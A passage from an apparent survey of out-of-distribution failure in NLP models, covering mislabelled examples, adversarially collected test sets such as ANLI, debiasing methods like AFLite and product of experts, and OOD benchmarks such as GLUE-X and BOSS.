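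Forgettable examples were a poor training set by themselves. BERT-base scored 49.6% on MNLI when fine-tuned only on its 17,748 forgettable examples, compared with 74.7% when fine-tuned on the same number of random examples. Toneva and colleagues had found that they could leave out many unforgettable examples without losing accuracy, but they trained image classifiers and did not leave out all the unforgettable examples.

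### Wrong labels among the hardest examples

Training on more examples like the hardest ones will not help if their labels are wrong. To test whether cartography could find such labels, Swayamdipta and colleagues reversed 1% of the labels in WinoGrande, choosing examples that had been easy to learn. After retraining, the model had much lower confidence on most of these examples.

They then trained a small classifier to recognise reversed labels from confidence alone, and applied it to the original datasets. It flagged 31 of about 40,000 examples in WinoGrande and about 15,000 of 500,000 in SNLI. Two of the researchers relabelled a sample of SNLI pairs without seeing the original labels. They judged 76% of the flagged pairs to be mislabelled or ambiguous, compared with 4% of the others.

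Most examples that are hard to learn still have usable labels. Even if all 15,000 flagged SNLI pairs were in the hardest-to-learn third, they would make up only about 9% of it. This may be why training on that third still slightly improved the OOD score.

Labelling errors are more common among the examples with the lowest PVI. Ethayarajh and colleagues listed the ten lowest-PVI test sentences in CoLA, a dataset of sentences labelled as grammatical or ungrammatical, and concluded that some were mislabelled. One was "Cynthia chewed", which CoLA labels ungrammatical, although "chew" does not always need an object.

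The same problem affects newer benchmarks. In SWE-bench Verified, models fix problems in real software, and automatic tests check the results. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (September 2026) and The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on* report on an audit that OpenAI released in February 2026. OpenAI examined 138 problems that models often failed and found that at least 59.4% of them (about 82 problems, or 16% of the benchmark) had flawed tests that reject correct solutions. The audit did not measure how common such flaws are among problems that models usually solve.

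Wrong labels alone can produce an apparent OOD failure, even when the model uses no shortcut and no question is too hard for it. A model that always gave the true answer would score 98% on an ID test with 2% wrong labels and 90% on an OOD test with 10% wrong labels.

### Test sets written to fool a model

Some researchers collect hard examples by asking people to write them while a model tries to answer. To build *Adversarial NLI* (ANLI), Nie and colleagues gave workers a passage and a label and asked for a hypothesis that the model would classify wrongly. Workers had up to five or ten tries. For the test set, at least two other people had to agree with the label. Workers wrote the first round against BERT-large and the next two against groups of RoBERTa models.

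The table shows accuracy after fine-tuning on SNLI and MNLI only. Guessing would give 33%.

| Model | MNLI | Round 1, against BERT | Round 2, against RoBERTa | Round 3, against RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 86.7% | 0.0% | 28.9% | 28.8% |
| RoBERTa | 90.8% | 47.6% | 25.4% | 22.1% |

BERT scored zero on round 1 because that round kept only examples that this model got wrong. RoBERTa got nearly half of the same examples right. It did worse than BERT on the later rounds, although it is the better model on MNLI, so ANLI scores partly depend on which model the workers were trying to fool. But BERT also scored below chance on rounds 2 and 3, so those examples were hard for both models.

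Nie and colleagues argue that workers found weaknesses of a whole class of models, because the groups of RoBERTa models also scored below chance. Those models shared the same pre-training and differed in their random seeds. The result therefore shows that the weaknesses were not limited to one fine-tuning run, but it does not show that models with other designs share them.

ANLI's creators counted about 58% of a sample of its examples as requiring outside knowledge or reasoning about facts, and 3% to 4% as ambiguous or having debatable labels. Williams, Thrush and Kiela later labelled all three development sets with a more detailed list of inference types in *ANLIzing the Adversarial Natural Language Inference Dataset* (2020).

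ANLI also contains dataset bias. A RoBERTa model trained on ANLI and older datasets scored 48.9% on round 2 and 44.4% on round 3, while a version that received only the hypotheses scored 46.3% and 42.8%. Cues in the hypotheses could therefore account for much of the full model's accuracy on these rounds.

Bartolo, Roberts and colleagues (*Beat the AI*, 2020) used a similar method to collect questions about Wikipedia paragraphs. They made three sets of questions, each designed to fool a different model. The table gives F1 scores for people and for new copies of the models, trained only on SQuAD.

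| Questions written against | People | BiDAF | BERT-large | RoBERTa-large |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No model (SQuAD) | – | 70.1 | 86.9 | 86.3 |
| BiDAF | 78.5 | 21.3 | 60.5 | 64.3 |
| BERT-large | 76.9 | 17.3 | 35.9 | 43.5 |
| RoBERTa-large | 73.7 | 16.8 | 28.9 | 26.7 |

Questions written to fool a stronger model were harder for every model and slightly harder for people, which is evidence of general difficulty. RoBERTa scored only about two points below BERT on the questions written to fool RoBERTa. Some errors were specific to a single training run. The original models got none of the questions written to fool them exactly right, while retrained copies that differed only in their random seeds got 11% to 20% of the development questions exactly right.

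Bowman and Dahl argue that examples that current models fail on are neither necessary nor sufficient for a good benchmark. Any imperfect model would score zero on a test made entirely of its own errors. A new model can top the leaderboard even if it makes no fewer errors than the model that workers tried to fool, as long as its errors are different. Selecting failures can also remove examples that test skills the older model has mastered, so the test no longer covers the whole task.

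Phang, Chen, Bowman and colleagues (2021) tested these concerns with 18 pre-trained models in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*. On rounds 2 and 3 of ANLI, most models scored at chance, RoBERTa-large scored well below it, and the largest DeBERTa models, which have a newer design, scored above it. The researchers conclude that the examples are harder for all models but lower the targeted model's performance most. They call this evidence limited because they tested only two of the targeted models.

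They had stronger evidence against filtering, which selects hard examples from an existing test set by removing those that simple classifiers get right. When they filtered MNLI with their strongest model, no model scored above 45% on the remaining examples. The ranking of models changed with the model used for filtering, and annotators agreed less on the remaining examples. They did not show either of these last two problems for ANLI or the questions collected by Bartolo and colleagues. The changes in ranking may also be mostly noise, since small differences decide the order when every model is close to chance.

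The training results of Bartolo and colleagues are evidence against part of the criticism. After training on 10,000 ordinary SQuAD questions, RoBERTa scored 22.1 F1 on questions written to fool it. Training on 10,000 questions written to fool BiDAF, a much older model without this kind of pre-training, raised the score to 39.9, almost as high as the 41.0 it reached after training on questions written to fool RoBERTa itself. The BiDAF and RoBERTa sets must therefore share something a model can learn. Part of this could be the habits of people trying to fool a model, but training on the BiDAF set also raised RoBERTa's score on Natural Questions, a dataset collected without a model, from 62.8 to 66.9.

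Bartolo and colleagues recommend writing questions against several models at once, so that the result depends less on any one model. Phang and colleagues think this could make filtering fairer too, but it would take more resources and would still select too many examples with disputed labels. They advise against judging a test set's difficulty by the score of the model it was written to fool. Bowman and Dahl would limit adversarial writing to occasional competitions in which people try to fool several systems and compare how hard each one is to fool.

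## Does removing the bias improve performance under shift?

If shortcuts cause OOD failure, making a model rely on them less should raise its OOD scores. Debiasing methods try to do this by changing the training data or the training objective, so we can use them to test the claim. A higher score on a challenge set is fairly weak evidence if researchers designed the set to be sensitive to the same shortcut. A gain on text chosen without regard to the shortcut would be better evidence.

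We should expect that gain to be smaller, though. In the invented bias case, the model got 95% of the examples that fit the shortcut right and 40% of those that contradict it. Suppose debiasing changes these figures to 92% and 70%. On an even mix, accuracy rises from 67.5% to 81%. On a test where only 5% of the examples contradict the shortcut, it falls from 92.25% to 90.9%. The same change can therefore raise accuracy on a challenge set and slightly lower it on an ID test.

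### Filtering out predictable examples

AFLite, short for "lightweight adversarial filtering", removes examples that simple classifiers can label correctly. *WinoGrande* (2019) introduced the method while building the dataset of that name. Le Bras, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Filters of Dataset Biases*, then applied it to existing datasets. For SNLI, it works like this:

1. Fine-tune RoBERTa-large on a random tenth of the data and set that tenth aside. Use the model to turn each remaining example into a list of numbers.
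2. Split the remaining examples at random, train a linear classifier on one part, and record its predictions on the other. Repeat this with many random splits.
3. Give each example a predictability score, which is the share of its recorded predictions that were correct.
4. Remove the k examples with the highest scores, provided that they reach a threshold, and go back to step 2. Stop when fewer than k examples reach the threshold or the dataset is down to its target size.

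An example that the classifiers get right in 58 of 60 predictions scores 0.97 and will probably be removed early, while one they get right in 20 of 60 will probably stay. Repeating the process matters because each removal changes what the next classifiers can learn.

Le Bras and colleagues used AFLite to cut SNLI from 550,000 pairs to 182,000. They trained RoBERTa-large separately on the filtered pairs, on all of SNLI, and on 182,000 randomly chosen pairs. The HANS rows cover only the pairs on which the heuristic fails, and the stress tests contain automatically generated examples.

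| Test | All of SNLI | Random 182,000 | Filtered 182,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| HANS, lexical overlap | 88.4% | 56.6% | 94.1% |
| HANS, subsequence | 28.2% | 19.6% | 46.3% |
| HANS, constituent | 21.7% | 13.8% | 38.5% |
| NLI Diagnostics, knowledge | 51.8% | 56.4% | 53.9% |
| Stress tests, competence | 77.9% | 68.4% | 79.1% |
| Stress tests, noise | 79.8% | 78.6% | 79.5% |

Filtering helped a lot on HANS and made little difference elsewhere. On the NLI Diagnostics pairs that test who did what to whom, accuracy fell from 72.6% to 69.9%. Still, training on a third of the data worked about as well as training on all of it, which is impressive. But the HANS results leave out the entailment pairs, so we cannot tell how much of the gain came from answering "non-entailment" more often.

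Filtering also makes the data harder. In another experiment, Le Bras and colleagues filtered SNLI more strictly, down to 92,000 training pairs, and filtered the development set too. RoBERTa's accuracy fell from 92.6% to 62.6%, partly because the filter had removed the kind of example it gets right. A hypothesis-only version fell from 72.0% to 48.5%, so the filter had removed many of the cues in the hypotheses. Human accuracy also fell, from 88.1% to 77.8%, and the researchers accept that the filter may remove examples that are genuinely easy. AFLite therefore changes both bias and hardness, and the gain on HANS could come from either.

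In *Fighting Bias with Bias* (2023), Reif and Schwartz recommend the opposite, amplifying the biases in training sets. This is a sensible way to test debiasing methods if, as Schwartz and Stanovsky argue, nobody can remove every spurious correlation from a dataset. A method that works when the shortcut is nearly always right should also cope with weaker biases. An ordinary model trained on the amplified data would probably do worse under shift, since it would have fewer minority examples to learn from.

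### Editing examples to change their labels

In *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019) paid crowd workers to change an example's label with as few edits as possible. One worker made a film review positive by changing "worst" to "wildest" and three stars to eight. The rest of the review, including any mention of the genre, appeared once with each label. In a linear model trained on the original and edited reviews together, words such as "horror" and "romantic" no longer predicted sentiment.

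Training BERT on about 1,700 film reviews and their edited versions, instead of 3,400 unedited reviews, raised its accuracy from 80.0% to 85.1% on Amazon reviews, from 79.3% to 82.9% on tweets and from 85.3% to 89.4% on Yelp reviews. Its accuracy on the original film reviews fell from 90.2% to 88.5%. Across five kinds of model and three OOD tests, training on the edited data gave better results in 14 of 15 comparisons.

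These test sets were not designed around a shortcut, so this is the general improvement we would expect if dataset bias had been limiting the models' performance. But the workers mostly edited words that express an opinion, so the models may also have improved because they learned more about those words.

The evidence from NLI is weaker. Kaushik and colleagues had workers edit either the premise or the hypothesis of SNLI pairs. BERT trained on 8,300 original and edited pairs correctly classified 64.6% of test pairs with edited premises, compared with 44.6% after training on 8,300 ordinary SNLI pairs. But those test pairs came from the same editing process as the edited training pairs. Accuracy on ordinary SNLI pairs also fell from 77.8% to 73.5%.

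Huang, Liu and Bowman (2020), in *Counterfactually-Augmented SNLI Training Data Does Not Yield Better Generalization Than Unaugmented Data*, trained on the same data and tested on MNLI, which covers many more kinds of text. RoBERTa-base did no better when trained on the edited data than on the same amount of ordinary SNLI data. It did do better than when trained on the 1,700 original pairs alone, so the edits had some value as extra data. But the edits added less variety than new examples would have. The edited set contained about 42,500 distinct four-word sequences, compared with 60,200 in the ordinary set.

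Huang and colleagues also used a test that adds "and false is not true" to every hypothesis, which leaves the correct label unchanged. Models trained on the edited data did worse on this test than even those trained on the 1,700 original pairs. The researchers suspect that the edits strengthened the link between negation and contradiction, which fits the counts in He's talk.

Joshi and He (2021), in *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data*, explain why edits can also make a model ignore useful features. They use a linear model in which each example has reliable features x_r and spurious features x_s:

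$$x_r \mid y \sim \mathcal{N}(y\mu_r, I), \qquad x_s \mid y \sim \mathcal{N}(y\mu_s, I)$$

The label y is +1 or −1, and each feature varies around its mean with a variance of 1. If μ_r and μ_s both have length 1, training on unedited data gives the reliable and spurious features weights of μ_r/3 and μ_s/3, so the model relies on both equally. Suppose editors then flip the label by changing all the reliable features and nothing else. In the combined original and edited data, the spurious features no longer predict the label, so their weight falls to zero.

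If the editors change only some of the reliable features, the weights of the others fall to zero along with those of the spurious features, because nothing in the data distinguishes the two. Joshi and He prove that the resulting model can be worse than one trained without edits. In their NLI example, the editor turns an entailment into a contradiction by changing "eating" to "drinking". A model trained on many such pairs might learn to compare verbs and overlook a change from "two children" to "three children".

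They found this in SNLI too. RoBERTa trained on pairs that workers had edited only by inserting words scored 79.3% on other insertions, compared with 74.9% after ordinary training. But it scored only 55.0% on edits that changed a negation, compared with 69.3% after ordinary training. On BoolQ, however, a set of yes-or-no questions about short passages, training on word replacements improved accuracy on every kind of edit they tested. Accuracy on MNLI also rose when they mixed more kinds of edits without increasing the amount of data.

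Variety may therefore matter more than keeping the edits small. In *NeuroCounterfactuals*, Howard, Singer and colleagues (2022) used a language model to rewrite reviews more freely, and in some settings these rewrites worked better as training data than the human edits.

### Training alongside a model of the bias

Other methods leave the data alone and change what the model gains by learning the shortcut. The best known is product of experts, which Clark, Yatskar and Zettlemoyer (2019), in *Don't Take the Easy Way Out*, and He, Zha and Wang (2019), in *Unlearn Dataset Bias in Natural Language Inference by Fitting the Residual*, developed at about the same time. It starts with a bias model, which learns to predict the label from incomplete information, such as the share of hypothesis words that occur in the premise. The main model then trains on the full text, but the loss depends on the product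 of the two models' probabilities:

$$\hat{p}(y\mid x) = \frac{p(y\mid x)\,b(y\mid x)}{\sum_k p(k\mid x)\,b(k\mid x)}$$

Here p comes from the main model and b from the bias model, which no longer changes. At test time, researchers use the main model alone.

Suppose there are two labels and the main model gives each a probability of 0.5. If the bias model gives the correct label 0.9, the combined probability is 0.45/(0.45 + 0.05) = 0.9. The size of the gradient is one minus this probability, or 0.1, so the main model learns little from the example. If the bias model gives the correct label only 0.1, the combined probability is 0.1 and the gradient is 0.9. In ordinary training, the gradient would be 0.5 in both cases.

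We can apply this to the classifier with two weights, whose shortcut was right 95% of the time. If the bias model gives a probability of 0.95 to the label the shortcut predicts, then on the first step the majority examples raise the shortcut weight by 0.95 × 0.05 and the minority examples lower it by 0.05 × 0.95. These cancel, so the weight stays at zero. The reliable weight rises by 0.3 × 0.095, or about 0.03, which is only a fifth as much as in the first step of ordinary training. But the classifier gets every example right after this one step, instead of after about 260.

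With more training, the main model's shortcut weight becomes negative. The two models' combined shortcut weight is the same as before, about 1.47, but the bias model alone contributes ln 19, or 2.94. The main model's weight therefore settles near −1.47, and the model treats the shortcut as evidence against the label the shortcut predicts.

Clark and colleagues observed overcorrection in a more complicated case, where a second cue indicated when the shortcut was unreliable. In those cases, the main model gave the shortcut's label an average probability of 22.5%, although an unbiased model would have given it about 33%. Their learned mixin raises b to a power g(x) that the main model computes for each example. If the main model sets g(x) to zero, b has no effect and the main model can learn the shortcut itself, so another version adds a penalty to discourage this.

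They also tested these methods on SQuAD with Jia and Liang's distracting sentences. The bias model chose sentences that shared important words with the question. Product of experts raised BiDAF's AddSent score from 42.5 to 47.2 F1, and the learned mixin with the penalty raised it to 51.8. The bias model ignored pronouns and numbers because the researchers knew that the distracting sentences never repeat those from the question. Some of the improvement depended on this knowledge of how the test was made, since the scores without the adjustment were 44.4 and 48.3.

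He and colleagues compared three bias models for MNLI. One received only the hypothesis, one received the words of both sentences without their order, and one received handcrafted features that included word overlap and negation. The table gives BERT-base's accuracy on MNLI, its F1 for non-entailment on HANS, and, in the last two columns, its F1 for entailment on two stress tests. Both stress tests append irrelevant phrases, one to add a negation and the other to reduce word overlap.

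| Bias model | MNLI | HANS lexical | HANS subsequence | HANS constituent | Negation | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84.5% | 7.8 | 0.4 | 11.9 | 2.4 | 19.2 |
| Hypothesis only | 84.3% | 79.8 | 23.7 | 40.8 | 7.3 | 27.5 |
| Unordered words | 82.1% | 75.2 | 29.5 | 40.3 | 17.9 | 18.3 |
| Handcrafted features | 81.7% | 70.9 | 41.2 | 61.0 | 4.3 | 15.0 |

The gains on HANS are large, and the model did not simply switch from predicting entailment to predicting non-entailment. With the handcrafted features, accuracy on the lexical overlap part rose from about 4% to 62% for non-entailments and fell from about 99% to 87% for entailments. We estimated these accuracies from the F1 scores for the two labels, which is possible because HANS is balanced.

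It is less clear that the gains came from removing the word-overlap shortcut. Debiasing with the hypothesis-only model gave the best result on the lexical overlap part of HANS, even though that model cannot measure overlap. He et al. also trained the debiased BERT models for eight epochs and the ordinary one for four. Longer fine-tuning often improves HANS scores without debiasing, so it may explain part of the difference.

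The stress test results are also a problem for the simple explanation. The handcrafted bias model includes both negation and word overlap, yet the main model's entailment score hardly improved on the negation test and fell on the overlap test. He et al. suggest that the added phrases may disturb models in other ways. If so, the tests present models with unfamiliar text as well as a reversed bias.

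### When nobody has identified the shortcut

Product of experts requires researchers to know roughly what the shortcut is. *Towards Debiasing NLU Models from Unknown Biases* (Utama et al., 2020) avoids this requirement through self-debiasing, in which the bias model is a model trained only briefly on a small sample. The method relies on models learning shortcuts first, as BERT did with word overlap.

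Just Train Twice resembles the extra training on forgettable examples. It trains a model once, then gives extra weight in a second round to the training examples that the model got wrong. But a model that has learned little will also fail on complex and mislabelled examples, so neither method changes only the model's reliance on shortcuts.

Group distributionally robust optimization (group DRO), which Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues tested on MNLI, requires researchers to assign the training examples to groups. It minimises the loss of whichever group is doing worst:

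$$\min_\theta \max_g \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P_g}\big[\ell(\theta; x, y)\big]$$

Here θ stands for the model's parameters, ℓ for the loss and P_g for the distribution of examples in group g. In the two-weight classifier, the groups would be the examples that fit the shortcut and those that contradict it. Both groups start with the same loss. If training weights them equally, the first step adds nothing to the shortcut weight and 0.15 to the reliable one. This is as fast as ordinary training, but it requires knowing which examples belong to the minority.

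Group DRO also has little effect once a model fits its training data almost perfectly, as BERT did on MNLI, because every group's training loss is then close to zero and there is hardly any difference between groups to correct. Researchers therefore have to stop training early or regularize the model more strongly.

Invariant risk minimization, which Arjovsky and colleagues proposed in 2019, uses training data from several environments, such as different sources of text. It looks for features for which the same classifier is optimal in every environment. Suppose a shortcut is right 95% of the time in one environment and 80% in another. For a classifier that used only this shortcut, the best weight would be ln 19, or 2.94, in the first and ln 4, or 1.39, in the second. No single weight is best in both, so the method should reject the shortcut.

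Invariant risk minimization does not penalize a shortcut that is equally reliable in every training environment, and suitable environments are hard to find in NLI. The word-overlap imbalance is similar across several of MNLI's genres, which are an obvious choice of environments.

A more recent method, by Li, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *DBR*, tries to find the shortcut words in each example automatically. It first uses the gradients of an ordinary fine-tuned model to select the words that most affect its prediction. A bias model then predicts the label from those words alone. DBR measures how confident this prediction is by the variance of its K label probabilities:

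$$s^2 = \frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{j=1}^{K}(p_j-\bar{p})^2$$

With three labels, probabilities of 0.9, 0.05 and 0.05 give a variance of 0.24, while complete certainty gives 0.33. DBR rescales the variances in each batch to run from 0 to 1 and uses the result as the probability of masking the selected words. If the variances in the batch range from 0 to 0.33, the selected words in this example have a 72% chance of being masked. The training loss also penalizes any difference between the model's predictions with and without the mask.

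A confident prediction shows that the selected words predict the label, but not that the link is spurious. Li and colleagues give the example of "excellent" in a film review, which influences the prediction for a good reason. Masking words only some of the time limits the harm from hiding useful words like this. It also scored slightly higher on HANS than masking them every time (68.6% compared with 67.4%).

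### Gains on challenge sets and losses elsewhere

The table compares ID and OOD results for several methods. Reweighting multiplies each example's loss by one minus the probability the bias model assigns to the correct label. The DBR results on MNLI use its mismatched development set, which comes from different genres than the training data. Li and colleagues took the reweighting result on QQP from another paper.

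| Method and model | ID test | ID, before → after | OOD test | OOD, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual edits, BERT | IMDb | 90.2% → 88.5% | Amazon reviews | 80.0% → 85.1% |
| Reweighting, BERT | MNLI | 84.2% → 83.5% | HANS | 62.4% → 69.2% |
| Product of experts, BERT | MNLI | 84.2% → 83.0% | HANS | 62.4% → 67.9% |
| DBR, BERT | MNLI | 84.5% → 84.5% | HANS | 62.4% → 68.6% |
| Product of experts, BiDAF | SQuAD | 80.6 → 78.6 F1 | AddSent | 42.5 → 47.2 F1 |
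| Learned mixin with penalty, BiDAF | SQuAD | 80.6 → 75.9 F1 | AddSent | 42.5 → 51.8 F1 |
| DBR, BERT | FEVER | 85.6% → 86.4% | FEVER-Symmetric | 63.1% → 66.4% |
| DBR, BERT | QQP | 91.0% → 90.7% | PAWS | 33.5% → 41.8% |
| Reweighting, BERT | QQP | 91.0% → 85.2% | PAWS | 33.5% → 57.4% |

ID accuracy usually falls, as expected when a model stops using a cue that works on ID data. The loss can be much larger for weaker models. In He and colleagues' experiments, the decomposable attention model's accuracy on MNLI fell from 72.2% to 58.8% with the handcrafted bias model. Clark and colleagues also point out that the main model has less useful training data, because it has less need to solve examples that the bias model already gets right.

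The gains on HANS are also modest. With BERT-base, DBR scored 68.6% in 2025, about the same as simple reweighting in 2019. RoBERTa-large scored 77.1% without any debiasing in Tu and colleagues' earlier experiments. Differences of a few points may partly be noise, since identical BERT models vary so much on HANS, and Clark and colleagues noticed high variance between their runs. On PAWS, even the best result in the table is lower than a model would get by always answering "not a paraphrase".

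Researchers can also make a method look better by tuning it on the challenge set. Clark and colleagues used the OOD test set itself to choose the strength of the learned mixin's penalty, because they had no separate data with a similar shift. They acknowledge that this is an important caveat. Product of experts has no such setting, so its gain of 4.7 F1 on AddSent is more trustworthy than the learned mixin's 9.3, although both benefited from the adjusted bias model.

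A model can also score well on HANS and still be biased, because HANS cannot detect the shortcut at low word overlap. Rajaee and colleagues found that existing debiasing methods generally did not fix that shortcut, even when they worked on the usual challenge sets.

Debiasing need not remove information about the bias from a model. Mendelson and Belinkov reported in 2021 that a classifier trained on the internal representations of debiased models can still detect the bias. This doesn't prove that the models use the bias in their predictions, and we would not want them to lose information about word overlap, because overlap is often necessary for entailment. But the result suggests that a debiased model could easily start relying on the bias again if it were fine-tuned on biased data.

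### Adding a bias on purpose

Artificial biases allow a cleaner test because researchers can change the bias without otherwise changing the sentences. Clark and colleagues added a 0, 1 or 2 to the start of each MNLI hypothesis. The number matched the label 80% of the time in training and was random in the OOD test. They used a network without BERT's kind of pre-training.

| Training | Test with the same bias | Test with random numbers |
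|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, biased numbers | 86.5% | 69.4% |
| Product of experts, biased numbers | 81.3% | 76.3% |
| Ordinary, random numbers | 78.9% | 78.9% |

The model scored 9.5 points lower on the random test when trained with the biased numbers than when trained with random ones. The sentences were equally hard in both cases, so hardness cannot explain the drop. Product of experts recovered about 7 of those points. Its bias model used only the added number, so it captured exactly the right shortcut, which is rarely possible with a natural bias.

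He and colleagues varied the strength of a similar bias in SNLI by adding the name of a label to each hypothesis. Ordinary models performed well until the name matched the correct label in more than about 60% of the training examples. At 90%, they lost about 20 points on a test where the added names were random. With product of experts and a hypothesis-only bias model, they lost at most about 5 points.

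When the name was correct in every training example, both kinds of training failed completely. The bias model then predicts every label perfectly, so the main model gets zero gradient and learns nothing. Product of experts can give minority examples more weight, but only if the training data contains some.

These experiments show that dataset bias can cause a large OOD drop without any change in hardness, and that reducing the model's reliance on the bias can recover most of the lost performance. For natural biases, the improvements on HANS and AddSent suggest that shortcuts cause at least some of the failures on those test sets. The evidence for a broader effect comes mainly from the sentiment results, since edited NLI data gave no advantage on MNLI and filtering SNLI barely changed most scores outside HANS.

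Dataset bias may still be a cause of failure even if removing it does not improve performance, because the model may have nothing better to use in place of the shortcut. In PAWS, for example, a model that no longer relies on word overlap still has to process complex sentences correctly.

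## How much of the out-of-distribution drop do these two causes explain?

Researchers built HANS, PAWS and AddSent to each make a particular shortcut fail. Ordinary text from a new source may contain far fewer examples where these shortcuts fail. To measure how much shortcuts and hard examples matter on ordinary text, we need tests that weren't designed around one weakness.

### How large is the drop?

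In *GLUE-X*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2022) tested 21 models on eight tasks from GLUE, a widely used collection of language-understanding datasets. They fine-tuned 19 of the models on GLUE's training sets and gave the other two, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, a few examples in the prompt. They then tested the models on 15 datasets from other sources. The fine-tuned models' scores fell by about 20% on average, relative to their in-distribution scores.

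The best model, ELECTRA-large, fell from 89.2 to 74.6. The table breaks this drop down by task and includes the scores of people who labelled 1,000 examples from each OOD dataset.

| Training set and task | OOD tests | ELECTRA-large, ID → OOD | People, OOD |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2, sentiment | IMDb, Yelp, Amazon, Flipkart | 97.3 → 94.7 | 92.4 |
| MNLI, inference | other MNLI genres, SNLI, SICK | 89.3 → 76.9 | 84.1 |
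| QNLI, matching answers to questions | NewsQA | 93.7 → 80.4 | 81.1 |
| RTE, entailment | SciTail, HANS | 88.5 → 78.7 | 86.5 or 83.5 |
| MRPC, paraphrase | QQP, Twitter | 92.6 → 70.0 | 79.3 or 84.7 |
| QQP, paraphrase | MRPC, Twitter | 89.8 → 77.2 | 78.5 or 85.4 |
| STS-B, sentence similarity | SICK | 88.1 → 81.1 | 80.3 |
| CoLA, grammaticality | Grammar Test | 74.3 → 37.9 | 59.0 |

The paper gives two sets of human scores for three of the tasks and describes them as still being adjusted, so the average human score is either 80.1 or 81.3.

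CoLA accounts for 4.6 of the 14.6 points in the average fall. On the other tasks, ELECTRA-large lost 11.4 points on average. CoLA's OOD test comes from multiple-choice questions in high school English exams, with correct answers labeled acceptable and wrong ones unacceptable. One unacceptable example is "Is there a post office near here? Yes, there isn't." CoLA trains a model to classify sentences as grammatical or ungrammatical, but classifying this example correctly also requires detecting that the answer contradicts itself. Some of the drop on this test therefore probably comes from a change in what the labels mean.

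### What the human scores can tell us

People also scored lower on the OOD tests than on the ID tests, where they scored 87.1. They had only instructions and a few ID examples, so they had little chance to learn statistical cues from the training data. Their lower scores suggest that the OOD tests contain harder examples, more doubtful labels or labels that follow different rules.

A harder test can lower human and model accuracy by different amounts, so we can't subtract the human drop of 6 or 7 points from the model's 14.6 and attribute the remaining 8 or so to shortcuts. In the invented hardness case, a larger share of hard examples lowers the model's accuracy by 14 points. If people got 98% of the easy examples and 90% of the hard ones right, the same change would lower their accuracy by only 3.2 points. Subtraction would then attribute 10.8 points to shortcuts, even though the model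 used none.

Subtraction can also err in the other direction. People who have read only a few examples may not know a dataset's labelling rules, while a fine-tuned model has learned them from thousands of labels. On sentiment and sentence similarity, ELECTRA-large scored higher than people even on the OOD tests. The human scores are good evidence that the OOD and ID tests differ in more than their shortcuts, but they do not measure how much each difference matters.

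### The drop depends on the choice of test

A model's out-of-distribution (OOD) drop depends on which test sets researchers choose. Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2023) argue in *Revisiting Out-of-distribution Robustness in NLP* that earlier test sets were often too easy or too close to the training data. Their benchmark, BOSS, covers five tasks, each with one in-distribution dataset and three OOD datasets.

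They first choose a large and varied ID dataset. Then they collect candidate OOD datasets and keep at most one from each kind of source. They measure each candidate's similarity to the ID data by converting every text to a vector, averaging the vectors within each dataset, and calculating the cosine similarity of the averages. Finally, they train a model on the ID data and prioritize the candidates on which it does worst.

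For sentiment analysis, they trained T5-large on Amazon reviews, where it scored 90.9%. The table shows its accuracy on the six candidates. They chose the last three.

| Candidate | Kind of text | Labels | Average length | Similarity to Amazon | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DSC | product reviews | 2 | 130 | 86 | 95.6% |
| IMDb | film reviews | 2 | 229 | 37 | 92.7% |
| Yelp | reviews | 3 | 132 | 49 | 89.3% |
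| SST | sentences from film reviews | 3 | 19 | 34 | 75.2% |
| SemEval | tweets | 3 | 20 | 25 | 49.9% |
| DynaSent | sentences, many written to fool a model | 3 | 14 | 57 | 47.4% |

The model averaged 57.5% on the three chosen datasets, 33 points below its ID score, and 92.5% on the three rejected ones, slightly above it. Choosing datasets this way is reasonable for building a difficult benchmark, but the result does not estimate how much accuracy a model typically loses on new text. Even a small change in the test can lower accuracy. In *Robustness May Be More Brittle Than We Think*, Li, Hong and colleagues (2023) tested models on noisy images and found that those that did best at one noise level lost more than 10 points at the next.

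The table also suggests that hardness contributes to the drop. The three datasets with the lowest accuracy have the shortest texts, and a single sentence usually gives a model less evidence of the writer's opinion than a full review. The two datasets with the highest accuracy have no examples in the middle category, neutral. Both differences could affect accuracy even if the model had learned no shortcut from Amazon reviews. But the datasets differ in several ways, so we cannot tell from six scores which difference is responsible.

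### When ID accuracy predicts OOD accuracy

If new text mostly requires the same skills as the old text, models that do better ID should also do better OOD. Awadalla, Wortsman and colleagues (2022) checked this in *Exploring The Landscape of Distributional Robustness for Question Answering Models* with more than 350 models of 11 million to 175 billion parameters. They used SQuAD as the ID dataset and 15 other question-answering datasets as OOD tests, including questions about news stories, medical articles and film plots.

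Nearly all the models did worse OOD, but for fully fine-tuned models the ID score predicted the average OOD score well. The relationship is close to a straight line if both scores are converted to logits, where logit(p) = ln(p/(1 − p)). They call a model more robust if it does better OOD than this line predicts. We can write its effective robustness as

$$\rho = \text{OOD} - \hat{p}, \qquad \mathrm{logit}(\hat{p}) = a + b\,\mathrm{logit}(\text{ID})$$

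where a and b come from fitting the line to the fully fine-tuned models. Suppose that a is −0.6 and b is 0.8. A model with an ID score of 80% should then score about 62% OOD, and one with 90% should score about 76%. A model that scored 80% ID and 70% OOD would have an effective robustness of about 7.5 points.

The design and size of a fine-tuned model had little effect on effective robustness. Two training methods intended to improve robustness, RXF and FreeLB, did not help either. Models that received no SQuAD examples, or only a few in the prompt, did better OOD than the line predicted. The best prompted model did about as well OOD as the best fine-tuned model, although it scored more than 10 points lower on SQuAD.

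Some datasets did not follow the general trend. Scores barely dropped on a new set of questions about Wikipedia, which is also SQuAD's source. On SearchQA, which pairs quiz questions with Google search results, better SQuAD scores brought only small gains. On DROP, fine-tuned models improved quickly once they passed about 70 F1 on SQuAD.

Yuan and colleagues found more variety when they changed the size of the model, the length of training, the amount of training data and the number of parameters that training could change. They describe three patterns:

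- In sentiment analysis, named entity recognition (finding names of people, places and so on) and most of the toxicity tests, OOD accuracy rose in a straight line with ID accuracy.
- In question answering, OOD accuracy rose slowly at first and then faster.
- In NLI, OOD accuracy mostly fell at first and then rose, forming a V.

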